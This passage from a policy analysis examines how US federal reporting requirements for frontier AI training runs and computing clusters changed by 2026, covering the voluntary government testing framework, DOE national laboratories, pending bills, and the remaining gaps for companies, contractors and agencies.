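| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results, and the location and power of clusters | Access to the model |
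| When | Before, during and after training | Up to 30 days before the company shares the model with "trusted partners" |
| Whether it is compulsory | Yes, once Commerce required it | No |

According to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, an earlier draft had a 90-day review period. They note that the order expressly rules out turning the review into mandatory licensing. The order contains no penalty for a company that declines and does not authorize the government to delay or block a release.

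This would not prevent BIS from sending a compulsory survey under the DPA, because a company that answers a survey gives information but does not need the government's permission to train or release anything. But the order gives BIS no reason to send one. The Congressional Research Service lists the order's tasks and the bodies responsible for them, and neither BIS nor DOE is among those bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the work on testing and early access.

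#### How it applies to a national laboratory

The later order seems to have been written for commercial developers, and it fits government developers poorly. Its 30-day review period is tied to release. A weapons laboratory that trained a model for its own classified work might never release it, so the review period would never begin, however capable the model was. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, required a company to report its plans and security measures even if it did not intend to release the model.

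The cyber capability test would also exclude most of the models the laboratories train. A model for designing proteins could be dangerous without being able to attack a computer. The 2023 Order set a much lower computation threshold for such models. The 2026 order has no equivalent, and it has no provision for reporting computing clusters.

An operating contractor could volunteer a model for review because it is a company, and a federal agency could presumably arrange a review without an executive order, but neither is required to.

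#### What the agencies had produced by the deadline

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the testing process and the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies would take part. A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web, which added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* notes that the official who confirmed the framework's completion to CBS gave no details of its contents.

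The administration did not publish the framework. The benchmarks and the threshold for which models are covered are classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials are to share the threshold with AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate". That might include researchers at a national laboratory, many of whom have security clearances, but outsiders cannot check whether a laboratory's model would be covered.

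Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. These precautions protect a company's model while the government holds it, but they don't show how well a laboratory protects its own models.

White House staff met companies on 4 August to discuss the framework. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The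 Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has access to it.

#### Whether it is really voluntary

Critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Events in June 2026 give this view some support. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

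Hayes and colleagues point out that the federal government is also an important customer, so a company that refuses may lose business even though it breaks no law. This suggests that the largest companies will usually take part. But the pressure so far has been about who may use finished models, and there is no sign that officials have used it to get regular reports on training plans or clusters.

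The same pressure would work differently on government developers, because DOE can already instruct its contractors and the President can instruct DOE. If these developers fail to share information with the rest of the government, it will be because nobody instructed them to.

### Memorandum 11 and the Department of Energy

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 three days after Executive Order 14409. It is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI in national security, partly by giving national security officials access to the most advanced models. It directs the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI technology.

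The Congressional Research Service suggests that this work could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. DOE might learn a lot about companies' security this way, and could use that knowledge to protect its own laboratories. But the task is to help secure AI, and the Service's account doesn't mention any requirement for DOE to report its own training runs or clusters.

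When Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum in June 2026, he also ended the agencies' duty to share AI safety test results with the Commerce Department. That duty applied to agencies much more clearly than anything in the 2023 Order. The rescission therefore seems to have ended more of the agencies' reporting duties than the revocation of the Order did in January 2025, unless a classified or unpublished instruction replaced the memorandum's requirement.

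### Bills in Congress and state laws

As of July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the subject, no federal statute had restored the reporting requirements. The Service described two proposals that would go beyond voluntary testing. H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would set up frameworks for transparency and assessment, and for security testing of frontier models.

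Both mainly concern what a model does when people use it. As the Service summarizes them, neither would create a register of large clusters or require notice of planned training. The Service does not mention models that federal agencies develop. A duty that Congress placed on any "person" or "company" would normally cover operating contractors, but probably not agencies unless Congress named them. Bills introduced in this Congress lapse when it ends in early January 2027.

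Some states, including California, have their own laws on frontier models, but these laws are aimed at private developers. In December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to preempt or penalize state AI rules he considered burdensome, according to the law firm DWT (2025).

### The gap for each group

Measuring the gap requires separating actual duties from those that would have applied if BIS had finished its rule. The table does this for private companies, operating contractors and federal agencies.

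| | Duties that ended | Duties the proposed rule would have created | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | No known continuing duty, but Commerce lost its instruction to impose one | Quarterly notices of large training runs and new clusters, and answers to BIS's questions | Voluntary testing and early access, and a BIS survey if BIS sends one |
| Operating contractors | None known | The same duties, for their own runs and for clusters that came into their possession | DOE's oversight, and a BIS survey if BIS sends one |
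| Federal agencies | None known under the Order, but they no longer have to share test results under the 2024 memorandum | Probably none | AI inventories, the yearly Genesis Mission report, and a BIS survey of doubtful validity |

Almost all the reports lost from private companies are ones that the rule would have required later. If the rule had taken effect by the end of March 2025, seven quarterly deadlines would have passed by December 2026. In 2024, BIS expected at most 15 companies to report each time. If 15 had done so, BIS would have received 105 notices. The number could have been higher, because several companies have greatly expanded their computing power since 2024.

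Operating contractors would have sent far fewer reports, because no laboratory is known to have trained a model large enough to require one and the older supercomputers were already in place. Their first report might have been about Equinox or Solstice.

The number was probably zero for agencies, because the rule probably did not cover them and none is publicly known to have trained a large enough model or acquired a large enough cluster without a contractor.

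### How much the gap matters

The case that the gap matters is mostly inferred, like the case against it, and is partly about timing. Companies began to pass the general threshold soon after BIS proposed its rule, so the government dropped the requirement just as it would have begun to produce information. In June 2026 officials were restricting access to models that were already finished. A notice of training plans would have shown them which companies to question and when, though not how capable the models would turn out to be.

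The DOE laboratories would have had almost nothing to report under the rule in 2024. But DOE has announced much larger computers since the Order was revoked, so the rule could have become useful by 2027.

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) included among its eight principles that the government should manage the risks of its own use of AI. On that principle, a government that asks companies about their most powerful models might be expected to keep similar records about its own models. This is a stronger argument for a new rule than a criticism of the old one, since the 2023 Order did not clearly require such records from agencies.

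Revoking the Order may have left only a small gap in reporting, because no government developer is known to have reported anything under it or to have been required to. DOE can also get most of the same facts from its contractors, and Commerce can ask DOE for them or send a survey.

This argument is more convincing for clusters than for training runs, which are easier to miss. A standing rule is useful because it requires the developer to report without being asked. Neither DOE's general oversight nor BIS's power to send surveys does that.

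This matters most for biological models. The Order's low threshold for them no longer applies, there is no sign that BIS sent the separate survey it had planned, and the 2026 order covers models based on their cyber capability. No known federal rule now requires a contractor that trains a large biological model on a government supercomputer to notify anyone outside DOE because of the model's size.
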